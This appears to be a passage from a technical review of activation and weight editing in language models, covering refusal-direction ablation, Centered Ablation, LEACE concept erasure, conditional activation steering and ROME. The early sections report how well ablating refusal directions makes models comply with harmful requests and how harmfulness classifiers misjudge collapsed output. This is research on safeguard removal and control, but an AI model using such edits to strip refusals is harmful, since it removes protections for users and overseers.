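| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.041 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 33.8 |
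| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.125 | 67.5 | 55.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.315 | 87.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.332 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.438 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.471 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 32.8 |

Centered Ablation made little difference where the overlap was small, but where the overlap was large it raised the share of answers preserved by 12 to 40 points. Ranking the models by overlap gave almost the same order as ranking them by this benefit (Spearman correlation 0.98). Researchers can calculate the overlap from stored activations before the model generates any text, so they could use it to identify models where centering is likely to help.

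But the correlation comes from only eight models, which fall into two clusters. All four Qwen models had an overlap of at most 0.125, while all the Llama and Gemma models were above 0.3, so the correlation could partly reflect some other difference between the families. Dang and Ngo have some evidence against this from directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear. Within every model, the greater an emotion's overlap, the more Centered Ablation reduced changes to stories about the other emotions. These were predicted changes to the next token, not differences in finished answers.

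The overlap doesn't predict whether harmful requests will succeed more often, so Dang and Ngo calculated how often plain ablation would change the top token on harmful prompts. The proportion was 8% in Llama-3.2-3B and 46% in Llama-3.1-8B, the two models where harmful requests did succeed more often, and at least 68% in the rest. Before generating any text with the last five models, they recorded which kind of benefit they predicted for each, and were right about four. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, which they expected to become more compliant but which only kept more of its benign answers.

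### When the text collapses

Under plain ablation, Gemma-2-9B's answers collapsed into repetition on half of the harmful requests, compared with 1% under Centered Ablation. An answer counted as collapsed if a compression program could shrink it to less than a fifth of its size. Ordinary prose of the same length shrinks only to about half.

The formula for the token scores may explain this. The footprint raises the scores of the same tokens at every step, and in Gemma-2-9B these include "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers", which are unrelated to the prompt. If the increase is small compared with the spread of the model's own scores, the highest-scoring token still depends on the prompt, but a larger increase outweighs the prompt, and similar tokens keep scoring highest.

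Dang and Ngo divided the typical size of the change by the spread of the model's scores. Of the 144 combinations of model, edit and calibration sample, only the six for Gemma-2-9B under plain ablation had a ratio above 1. Those six had an average collapse rate of 49.8%, compared with 0.6% for the other 138. However, a ratio of 1 isn't a sharp boundary. When they weakened plain ablation to three quarters of its strength in the same model, the ratio fell to about 0.77, but 20% of the answers still collapsed.

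### Choosing between the two repairs

ACE's offset has a larger effect on target inputs than Centered Ablation, but it also causes more collateral change. The offset keeps the whole difference between the group means, so its average score on harmful prompts should be 1/√(1 − ω²) times that of Centered Ablation. In the worked example the factor is 1.05 (4 divided by 3.8). Dang and Ngo confirmed the prediction to within 0.06 in all eight models. In three of the models, the success rate on harmful requests was clearly higher with the offset, by 3.7 points in one and 12.4 points in each of the other two.

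The unwanted effect was greater on benign prompts. In Gemma-2-9B and the two Llama models, the share of benign answers rewritten was 39 to 46 points higher with the offset than with Centered Ablation. In the Llama models, the offset also rewrote many more benign answers than plain ablation, which is unexpected because it is meant to centre the benign scores at zero.

Some of this comes from variation along the shared mean, as with the activation at (14, 0), and some from differences in the benign mean between tokens. Dang and Ngo fitted the offset at the last token of the prompt but applied the edit to every token of the answer, where the offset was wrong by about 0.2 on the cosine scale in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They then calculated the ratio of the average score on harmful prompts to the average size of the score on benign answer tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was 3.2 with the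 original offset and 14.8 after they refitted it on generated text. Centered Ablation reached 28.3 without refitting. Much of the offset's collateral change in that model may therefore come from measuring the zero point at the wrong token, and a researcher using ACE could correct this.

The scores don't explain every difference. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two repairs had almost identical average cosines on harmful prompts, but the offset succeeded 12.4 points more often and rewrote benign answers 8 points less often. Dang and Ngo conclude that this difference arises later in the answer.

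### A good detector can be a poor direction to ablate

A direction that separates harmful from benign prompts more cleanly may not be a better one to ablate. Of the directions Dang and Ngo tested, the one from linear discriminant analysis separated the prompts best. This method finds the direction with the largest separation between groups relative to the variation within each group. In Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random benign one 95% of the time, compared with 71% for the difference in means.

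Yet ablating the classifier's direction had less effect than ablating any other direction fitted to the same two sets of prompts. Across the three models tested, the success rate on harmful requests was between 2.9% and 23.8%, compared with 15.4% to 51.2% for the difference in means. Ablating the classifier's direction still had more effect than ablating a random one. The comparison used only one calibration sample.

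The footprint explains the result because ablation uses the same vector to select activations and to change them, and the tokens this vector affected most had nothing to do with refusal. The classifier identified harmful prompts well but changed them in the wrong way.

### Behaviours that no single direction carries

Moving the zero point doesn't help if the behaviour has only a small component along any one direction. On Gemma-2-9B, Centered Ablation removed the opening refusal, but 116 of 240 answers then turned away from the request later. The success rate stayed near 14%, about the same as under plain ablation when collapsed answers count as failures. The average cosine with the centred direction fell from 0.27 at the first token of the answer to between 0.09 and 0.13 afterwards, so the edit had much less to remove from later tokens.

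Emotional tone, which is spread over a whole story, was harder still to remove. Dang and Ngo prompted three models to write stories about a character who felt a given emotion, and ablated that emotion's direction. At normal strength, the edits reduced the share of stories in which a judge model detected the emotion by an average of 2.9 points. At triple strength, Centered Ablation removed 60% of the words for happiness, sadness or fear, but reduced that share by only 19 points. It also rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated benign prompts.

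### Measurements that miss the damage

None of the edits moved any model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by more than 0.7 points. Plain ablation of Gemma-2-2B raised it from 56.4% to 57.1% while changing 88% of the model's free-form benign answers. MMLU compares the scores of only four tokens, the letters of the possible answers. An edit that shifts all four scores about equally won't affect the result, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the edit left the model's prose unchanged.

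Dang and Ngo had another model compare edited and unedited answers in both orders, and it rated most pairs a tie, so a rewritten answer isn't necessarily worse. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model and edit, the shares of edited answers rated better and worse were within 10 percentage points of each other. The exception was ACE's offset on Gemma-2-9B, with 28% of answers rated worse and 4.5% better. Some of the rewriting may also come from text generation itself, because changing one token changes the context for every later token. Centered Ablation would change the first token on only about 4% of benign prompts in Gemma-2-2B, but it rewrote 71% of the answers.

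Automatic harmfulness classifiers can also mislead. The HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% of the collapsed answers from Gemma-2-9B as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labeled 98.3% as harmful, though the two classifiers agreed on fluent text. By Llama Guard 3's labels alone, plain ablation succeeded 64.8% of the time on this model, against 18.4% for Centered Ablation. When Dang and Ngo counted collapsed answers as failures, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%. Siu and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3 to compare plain ablation with ACE, so any collapsed text in their experiments could have inflated the success rates.

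## Does LEACE select inputs in the same way as directional ablation?

For a concept with two values, such as harmful and harmless, LEACE moves every activation along a single direction, the difference in means δ, which is also the usual choice for directional ablation. But LEACE uses a different vector to set how far each activation moves, so the two edits can move the same activation by very different amounts.

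### Linear guardedness means equal class means

*LEACE* proves that activations are linearly guarded against a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation. A linear predictor's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean. With a convex loss function (one that curves upwards, such as cross-entropy), the average loss on a class can't be lower than the loss at that average output. So if all the class means are the same, a linear predictor does no better than a constant predictor, which gives the same output for every input. If the means differ, a linear predictor with small weights along the difference will improve on the best constant predictor.

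This guarantee is about average loss, so a linear classifier can still be accurate. Suppose activations have one coordinate, and every example without the concept is at 0, while 90% of the examples with it are at −1 and the other 10% are at 9. Both groups have a mean of 0, so logistic regression can't get a lower average loss than a constant prediction. Yet a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly.

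Nonlinear classifiers can also use differences in spread. The covariance matrix, written Σ, records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In experiments on bird images, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that projecting out a direction and LEACE can both leave information about a concept in the covariance, and that a quadratic classifier recovers this information.

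Making the class means equal can also require removing more than the concept itself. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One coordinate represents the verb and another represents its number. Removing only the number coordinate leaves number predictable from the verb, so erasing all information about number would erase the verb as well. The class means differ in both coordinates, so δ has a component along each, and LEACE would change both. The overlap may be milder in real models. For English verbs, Guerner and colleagues found that LEACE gave a one-dimensional subspace containing a large share of the information about number, and that removing it disturbed other information relatively little.

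### The formula for a two-valued concept

Many edits make the class means equal, including one that moves every activation to the same point. LEACE is the affine edit that does so with the smallest average squared change. Its general formula is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the activations, whatever their class. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), called whitening, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The matrix Π then keeps only the part in the directions correlated with the concept. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x.

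A two-valued concept leaves only one correlated direction, which is δ after whitening. The projection onto it is

Π = Σ^(−1/2)δ δᵀΣ^(−1/2) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Substituting this into the general formula gives

x′ = x − δ[a·(x − μ)], where a = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The write vector δ and the selection vector a point the same way if activations vary equally in all directions, or more generally if δ lies along a principal axis of their variation. Otherwise, a points in a different direction from δ because it accounts for correlations between coordinates.

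The formula gives the same result whether Σ is the covariance of all the activations or the covariance within each class. The two matrices differ by a multiple of δδᵀ, which changes the length of Σ⁻¹δ but not its direction, and dividing by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ cancels the change in length.

### A worked example

Let δ = (2, 0), and let the covariance within each class be

S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The classes differ only in the first coordinate, but within each class the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The formula gives a = (0.5, −0.4). The table compares LEACE with a plain projection along δ, both measured from the overall mean. A score of 0.5 means the edit subtracts 0.5δ.

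| x − μ | Score under projection | Score under LEACE | After projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | (0, −1) | (−0.8, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.4 | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) |
| (0.8, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) |

The projection gives the first two activations, (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same score because they have the same first coordinate. LEACE also uses the second coordinate. Across both classes, activations whose second coordinate is 1 have an average first coordinate of 0.8. The activation (1, 1) is 0.2 above that average, so LEACE removes 0.2, or 0.1δ. A second coordinate of −1 predicts a first coordinate of −0.8, so LEACE removes 1.8, or 0.9δ, from (1, −1).

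In the third row, LEACE changes an activation that has no component along δ at all.

The two methods also leave different values in the first coordinate. Projection sets it to zero for every input, while LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate. After LEACE, later layers therefore still receive variation along δ, but only the part that can be predicted from the second coordinate. If the two classes are equally common, the average squared change is 2 under projection and 1.36 under LEACE.

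An orthogonal projection moves each point at right angles to a given surface, to the nearest place on it. Earlier work on erasure assumed that this must change the activations least. *LEACE* explains that equal means require the edit to delete δ but don't determine which surface the activations land on. In the example, they land on the line where the first coordinate is 0.8 times the second, instead of the line where the first coordinate is zero.

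The paper's own example is more extreme. Two examples with the concept are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and two without it are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2), so δ is (0, 2). Projection along δ moves one example from each group, (1, 2) and (−1, −2), by the full length of δ and leaves the other two unchanged. LEACE subtracts half of δ from both examples with the concept and adds half to both without it, so its average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for projection.

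### What each goal fixes

The general edit x′ = x − (a·x − b)w can serve two different goals, and each fixes a different part of it.

One goal is equal class means. After the edit, the difference between the means is

δ − (a·δ)w

This is zero only if w lies along δ. With w = δ, the only remaining condition is a·δ = 1, so the rest of a and the zero point can be chosen freely.

The other goal is to make one readout r·x zero for every input. After the edit, the readout is

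r·x − (a·x − b)(r·w)

For this to be zero for every x, a must lie along r and b must be zero. The write vector w can be any vector that isn't perpendicular to r, scaled so that r·w = 1 when a = r.

Both results follow from the definitions and hold in any model. They apply to edits along a single line at one layer, and they don't predict how later layers will respond.

Any a with a·δ = 1 makes the class means equal, so the choice among them affects only how much the activations change. Each edit subtracts the score times δ, so the average squared change is the squared length of δ times the average squared score. When the score is measured from the overall mean, its average square is aᵀΣa. The a that minimises this is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which gives LEACE.

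Directional ablation achieves both goals when r lies along δ. Concept erasure researchers call this edit mean projection. Ablating the difference in means therefore already gives linear guardedness, at least at the layer and token position where the researcher measured the means. The guarantee doesn't extend to other layers and token positions, where the difference in means may point in a different direction.

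If r comes from a classifier instead, ablation makes that classifier's readout constant but usually leaves the class means different. INLP ablates a classifier's direction in this way at each step. In the two-coordinate example, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to a. Ablating that direction leaves a difference in means of about (0.78, 0.98), which has length 1.25, down from 2. A new classifier can use this difference, so INLP would remove a second direction, which would leave nothing because the example has only two coordinates.

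| Edit | Selection vector | Write vector | Equal class means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | along δ | δ | yes |
| LEACE | along Σ⁻¹δ | δ | yes |
| One INLP step with classifier weights c | along c | along c | only if c lies along δ |

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists already knew that the vector that best detects a signal can differ from the vector along which the signal appears. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the first a filter and the second a pattern. A brain-computer interface needs a good filter to work out what a person intends from noisy recordings, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, which shows where the signal occurs.

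In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor. The recording is

x = (s + d, d)

Subtracting the second sensor from the first recovers the signal s exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal occurs only at the first sensor. A surgeon who relied on the filter's weights would wrongly think both sensors were equally involved.

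The same recording shows what happens when an edit uses each vector:

- **Ablating the pattern** gives (0, d), which removes the signal along with the first sensor's record of the distractor.
- **Ablating the filter** gives (d + s/2, d + s/2), which leaves half of the signal at the first sensor and adds half to the second, where there was none.
- **Selecting with the filter and writing along the pattern** gives (d, d), which removes the signal and nothing else.

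LEACE takes the last of these approaches when s and d are uncorrelated. Ablating the filter makes the two sensors' readings equal, so the filter's own readout is zero, but a classifier that adds the readings would detect as much of the signal as before. This may be partly why ablating the linear discriminant analysis direction, which is the same filter as LEACE's selection vector, had so little effect on refusal in Dang and Ngo's tests.

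Haufe and colleagues also gave a formula for turning a filter into its pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, a study that used the formula to find which brain areas a speech decoder relied on, states it in matrix form. For a single filter a, it becomes

pattern = Σa / (variance of a·x)

For LEACE's selection vector a, Σa is δ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) and the variance of a·x is 1/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The pattern is Σa divided by this variance, which equals δ. LEACE's two vectors are therefore a selection vector and its corresponding pattern.

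A filter's weights can also be large on coordinates that carry no information about the concept. Haufe and colleagues simulated two classes whose means differ by (3, 0), with correlated noise in the two coordinates. The best filter was proportional to (1, 2), so it gave the second coordinate twice the weight of the first, even though the class means are equal in the second. The filter's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone and 0.04 for the second. On this data, LEACE's score would also depend heavily on the second coordinate, but LEACE would change only the first.

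### The average change in each class

LEACE and mean projection differ in how much they change individual activations, but they move each class by the same amount on average. Let P be the share of examples that have the concept. The mean of the concept class differs from the overall mean by (1 − P)δ, and the mean of the other class differs from it by −Pδ. Since a·δ = 1, the average scores are 1 − P for the concept class and −P for the other class. Both edits therefore move the concept class by −(1 − P)δ on average and the other class by +Pδ.

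This holds for every edit that writes along δ, makes the class means equal and preserves the overall mean. If 10% of the examples have the concept, then on average they move by 0.9δ and the rest move by 0.1δ in the opposite direction. If the classes are balanced, each moves by 0.5δ on average.

When LEACE is fitted on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it therefore moves the average harmless activation as far as the average harmful one, and towards the harmful activations. Affine concept editing instead measures the score from the harmless mean. This subtracts a further Pδ from every activation, so only the harmful mean moves.

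These edits still differ in how widely the scores spread within a class. In the two-coordinate example with balanced classes, the scores of activations with the concept average 0.5 under both edits. Their standard deviation is 0.5 under projection and 0.3 under LEACE. If the scores follow a bell curve, projection moves about 16% of these activations further towards the concept instead of away from it, compared with about 5% under LEACE.

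Equal average changes partly explain why edits with different selection vectors can have similar effects on a model's behaviour. They don't guarantee similar effects, because the model's behaviour depends on individual activations and its later layers are nonlinear.

### Selecting by the true label

The scatter disappears if the edit can use the correct label of each example. EleutherAI, a research group whose members helped develop LEACE, derived this version and named it Oracle LEACE. For a two-valued concept,

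x′ = x + (P − Z)δ

where Z is 1 for an example with the concept and 0 for one without it. With balanced classes, the edit subtracts half of δ from every example with the concept and adds half to every other example. The write vector is still δ, but the score no longer depends on the activation.

The table shows what each method gains in the two-coordinate example, with balanced classes and all scores measured from the overall mean.

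| Edit | Standard deviation of scores within a class | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 0.5 | 2 |
| LEACE | 0.3 | 1.36 |
| Oracle LEACE | 0 | 1 |

Oracle LEACE makes the smallest average change that leaves the activations linearly guarded, but it needs a label for every input. EleutherAI warns that the edit can also increase the information that nonlinear predictors extract, because the size of the change depends on the label and so can reveal it. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

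A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation is a single number, which is 1 for 60% of examples with the concept and 40% of those without it, and 0 otherwise. The best guess from the activation is then right 60% of the time. The means differ by 0.2, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from examples with the concept and adds 0.1 to the rest. Both means are now 0.5, and a linear predictor learns nothing about the concept from the activation. But examples with the concept are now at −0.1 or 0.9, and the others are at 0.1 or 1.1, so anyone who knows these values can tell exactly which examples have the concept.

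Ordinary LEACE can't create information in this way, because it computes the new activation only from the old one. EleutherAI suggests using the oracle version on frozen models, since they can't adapt to the traces it leaves.

With too few examples, ordinary LEACE becomes equivalent to Oracle LEACE on the data used to fit it. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, there is usually a direction along which all the fitting examples of a class have the same score. LEACE uses such a direction because it minimises the average change, but the scores of new inputs along it may vary widely. The 128 prompts of each kind that Arditi and colleagues used may be enough to estimate a mean, but are far too few to estimate a full covariance. *LEACE* used samples of about 4.2 million tokens for its experiments on large language models.

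Researchers can avoid the most extreme fits by choosing a vector between the best linear filter and the difference in means, δ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a family of such vectors, indexed by a single number λ. Small values of λ give vectors close to the filter, and large values give vectors close to δ. Rescaling any of them so that a·δ = 1 gives a selection vector a that still makes the class means equal.

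### Comparing the methods in language models

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property of language, such as part of speech, by erasing the property and measuring how much worse the model predicts words. The test is useful only if the erasure removes little else.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares three erasure methods on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The researchers erased syntactic dependencies, which describe the grammatical role of each word, and part of speech, using one set of 45 categories and another of 12. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent.

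| Edit | Dependencies | Part of speech, 45 categories | Part of speech, 12 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random projections as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |

INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE used 41, 45 and 12. For dependencies and the finer version of part of speech, INLP reduced accuracy less than random projections did, so the drop isn't evidence that BERT relies on those properties. The controls for mean projection and LEACE used fewer random projections and left accuracy at about 94%. Mean projection and LEACE themselves reduced accuracy much more, which suggests that BERT relies on the properties they erased.

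Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the models the correct labels back to test whether the missing property explained the drop in accuracy. Accuracy recovered to about 97% for every property after mean projection and LEACE. After INLP it recovered to only 87% for dependencies and 92% for fine-grained part of speech, which indicates that INLP had removed other useful information.

INLP needs extra projections because each step writes along a classifier's weights instead of a difference in means, which leaves part of that difference for the next step to remove. The choice of method can also change what researchers conclude about a model. When *LEACE* applied both methods to BERT one layer at a time, erasing part-of-speech information had its largest effect at layer 6 under INLP and at layer 11 under LEACE. INLP had removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE had removed only 17.

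Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe mean projection and LEACE as highly comparable and recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute. But accuracy was 3 to 7 points higher after LEACE than after mean projection for all three properties. Both methods delete the same set of directions, the differences between class means, so this gap must come from the selection vectors, the zero point or errors in estimating them, rather than from the write vectors.

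The gap is much wider when the edit acts at every layer. *LEACE* erased part of speech from the input to each layer of seven language models and compared its method with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which is the same as mean projection for a two-valued concept. The table gives the prediction loss of four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | SAL |
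|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Removing the same number of random directions raised the loss by at most 0.09 in any model. The paper concludes that SAL does more collateral damage, and that researchers who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. But SAL also measures its projections from the origin, while LEACE measures them from the overall mean, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from the zero point and how much from the selection vector.

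LEACE can also harm a model's predictions. Using it repeatedly to erase part of speech left the largest Pythia model with a higher loss than a predictor that uses only how common each token is, which has a loss of 2.66 on the text used for the Pythia models. Part of speech may matter this much to language modelling, but the repeated edits may also be damaging something else.

### The cost of sparing a similar direction

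Choosing the selection vector separately makes it possible to remove one direction while leaving a similar one intact. Let v be the unit vector to remove, u the unit vector to keep, and ρ the cosine between them. Ablating v shortens u to √(1 − ρ²) of its length. An edit that writes along v can avoid this with the selection vector

a = (v − ρu) / (1 − ρ²)

Then a·v = 1, so the edit removes v completely, and a·u = 0, so it doesn't change u.

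The price is that the edit makes some other activations longer. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved that any linear map that preserves u and removes v must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). The proof takes the unit vector s that is at right angles to v and lies in the same plane as u and v:

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

The map sends v to zero and u to itself, so it sends √(1 − ρ²) s to u. It therefore stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²).

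| Cosine ρ | Length of u after ablating v | Minimum amplification if u is preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |

At a cosine of 0.9, the edit turns noise of size 1 along s into noise of size 2.29. If u and v lie on the same line, no linear map can meet both requirements.

Accepting a small error helps only a little when the directions are close. Suppose ρ is 0.99 and the edit may at most double the length of any activation. A second inequality from Samanta and colleagues then requires the error in u plus 0.99 times the surviving length of v to be at least 0.72, so an edit that nearly meets one goal must largely fail at the other.

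LEACE isn't designed to preserve any particular direction, and Samanta and colleagues note that the bound doesn't contradict LEACE's guarantee. In practice, LEACE tends to avoid changing activations along directions where they vary a lot, because such changes would raise the average squared change. It can therefore also stretch activations. In the two-coordinate example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 1), which is 1.28 times as long.

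Over many layers, LEACE can make activations grow until the computation fails, as happened at certain layers of some models in early experiments for *LEACE*. This never happened with SAL, because an orthogonal projection about the origin can't lengthen an activation. *LEACE* fixed the problem by blending the two edits just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The blend still erases the concept because a weighted average of two selection vectors that satisfy a·δ = 1 also satisfies it.

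Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in 30 small networks that compress 16 input features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct the features. They gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but also raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.044, close to the 0.046 from removing B's direction. When they instead left the compressed numbers unchanged and trained the output for B to stay inactive, detection of B from that output also fell to chance, but the error on A stayed at 0.020.

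## Can the choice of inputs and the change made to them be designed separately?

LEACE has its own selection vector, but its goal fixes the write vector at δ. Its score is also linear, so it is zero only for activations on one flat surface. Other methods drop one or both of these limits. In these methods, the score s(x) is chosen according to which inputs should change, and the write vector w according to how they should change.

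### Conditional activation steering

Adding a refusal vector to every activation makes a chat model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) proposed adding it only when the prompt meets a condition. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses one vector to check the condition and another to produce refusal.

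To find the behaviour vector v, which produces refusal, the researchers combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 contrasting pairs of response openings, such as "Sorry, I can't" and "Sure! Let me". They recorded the activations at these openings, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component. They found the condition vector c, which detects harmful prompts, by applying the same calculation to 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and 4,050 Alpaca instructions, with activations averaged over all tokens of each prompt. The data for v therefore contained no harmful instructions, and the data for c contained only prompts, without answers.

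The test compares an activation x with its own projection onto c. If c has length one, their cosine is

cos(x, (c·x)c) = |c·x| / ‖x‖

The gate opens if this number is on the chosen side of a threshold θ. In the general form x − s(x)w, the write vector w is −v, and the score s(x) is a fixed strength α when the gate is open and zero otherwise. Every prompt past the threshold therefore gets the same addition, αv, no matter how far past it is.

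The formula discards the sign of c·x, so an activation and its opposite get the same result. Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which doesn't change this. They can also set the gate to open on low values. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3, it opens when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048, so the edit acts on activations with almost no component along c. Ablating c would leave those activations almost unchanged.

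CAST runs the test once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt passes, CAST adds v at a set of later layers (layer 15 and layers 17 to 24 in Hermes 2 Pro) for every token the model then generates. Because CAST makes one decision for the whole answer, rather than scoring each token as ablation does, it can't respond if the answer turns harmful halfway through.

The researchers tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from the benchmark Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

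| Model | Harmful, unedited | Harmful, v always added | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unedited | Harmless, v always added | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
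| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

In six of the models, the gate produced 7 to 16 points less refusal on harmful prompts than always adding v. But it kept the rise in refusal of harmless prompts to at most 6.6 points over the unedited model. NeuralDaredevil's developer had already removed the model's refusal direction by ablation and then trained it further. Its activations still differed enough between harmful and harmless prompts for the gate to work, which fits the evidence from Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

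These rates probably overstate how well the method works. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, so the test prompts were close to those the researchers had used to fit the gate. Everyday Alpaca instructions are also easy to tell apart from requests for insults or crimes, and harmless questions about dangerous subjects would have been a harder test. The refusal count is also imprecise because it includes any answer containing a word such as "illegal", "harmful" or "sorry", which a compliant answer to a harmful request could easily contain.

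### Finding the threshold

To set up the gate, the researchers search over the first half of the layers, different thresholds and both directions of comparison. They keep the combination with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. This score is high only if the gate opens on most harmful prompts and few harmless ones.

The settings differ a lot between models. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr. For harmfulness, the gate opened on high similarity in four models and on low similarity in three. Some of this variation may arise because the researchers subtract the mean before they calculate c, but the test measures similarity from the origin. The offset shared by all activations therefore affects every similarity value, and the threshold search has to correct for this offset.

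Researchers can combine gates. Lee and colleagues built separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health questions and crime planning, and made a model refuse if any of several conditions was met. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one category, which worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions because legal opinions were closer in meaning to the other categories. Rules that added refusal for some topics and removed it for others tended to interfere with each other.

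### Keys and values in a weight edit

Weight edits can also separate the choice of inputs from the change made to them. As in the weight form of ablation, let W be the matrix that turns a block's internal vector t into its output Wt. Adding a matrix uaᵀ to W changes this output by (a·t)u, so a determines which inputs are changed, and u sets the direction of the change. In the form x − s(x)w, the score is −a·t and the write vector is u.

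ROME, short for rank-one model editing, uses an edit of this kind to change a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The key k is the internal vector that stands for the tower, and the value y is the output that would make the model give the new answer. The edited matrix must turn k into y. This holds if

u = y − Wk and a·k = 1

The value therefore determines what the edit writes, and the key constrains which inputs receive it. Many vectors a satisfy a·k = 1. ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary text least. If C is the average of ttᵀ over ordinary internal vectors t, the average squared score is aᵀCa, and the vector that minimises it is

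a = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

LEACE's selection vector has the same form, with δ in place of k and the covariance in place of C.

For example, let k = (1, 0) and C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so the two coordinates usually rise and fall together. Then a = (1, −0.8). The key scores 1 and receives the whole write, while the more ordinary input (1, 1) scores 0.2. If a were k, (1, 1) would also score 1 and receive the whole write.

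The score is still linear, so any input that isn't at right angles to a receives some of the write. Li, Xu and Xu (2026) point out in *ALOE* that a acts as an address for the edit, although this kind of method doesn't train it to distinguish a rewording of the request from a question about a neighbouring fact. They applied ROME to streams of 839 to 1,301 edits. In Qwen3-8B, it produced the new fact for about 98% of the edited requests, but its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was at most 0.20 out of 1. Small effects can add up over so many edits, so this doesn't show that a single edit would change unrelated answers as much.

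### Exact zeros from a linear edit

A linear selection vector gives chosen benign inputs a score of exactly zero if it is at right angles to all of them. AlphaEdit, another method for changing facts, uses a matrix P to remove from its selection vectors every direction found in a set of inputs to preserve, which leaves the vectors at right angles to those inputs.

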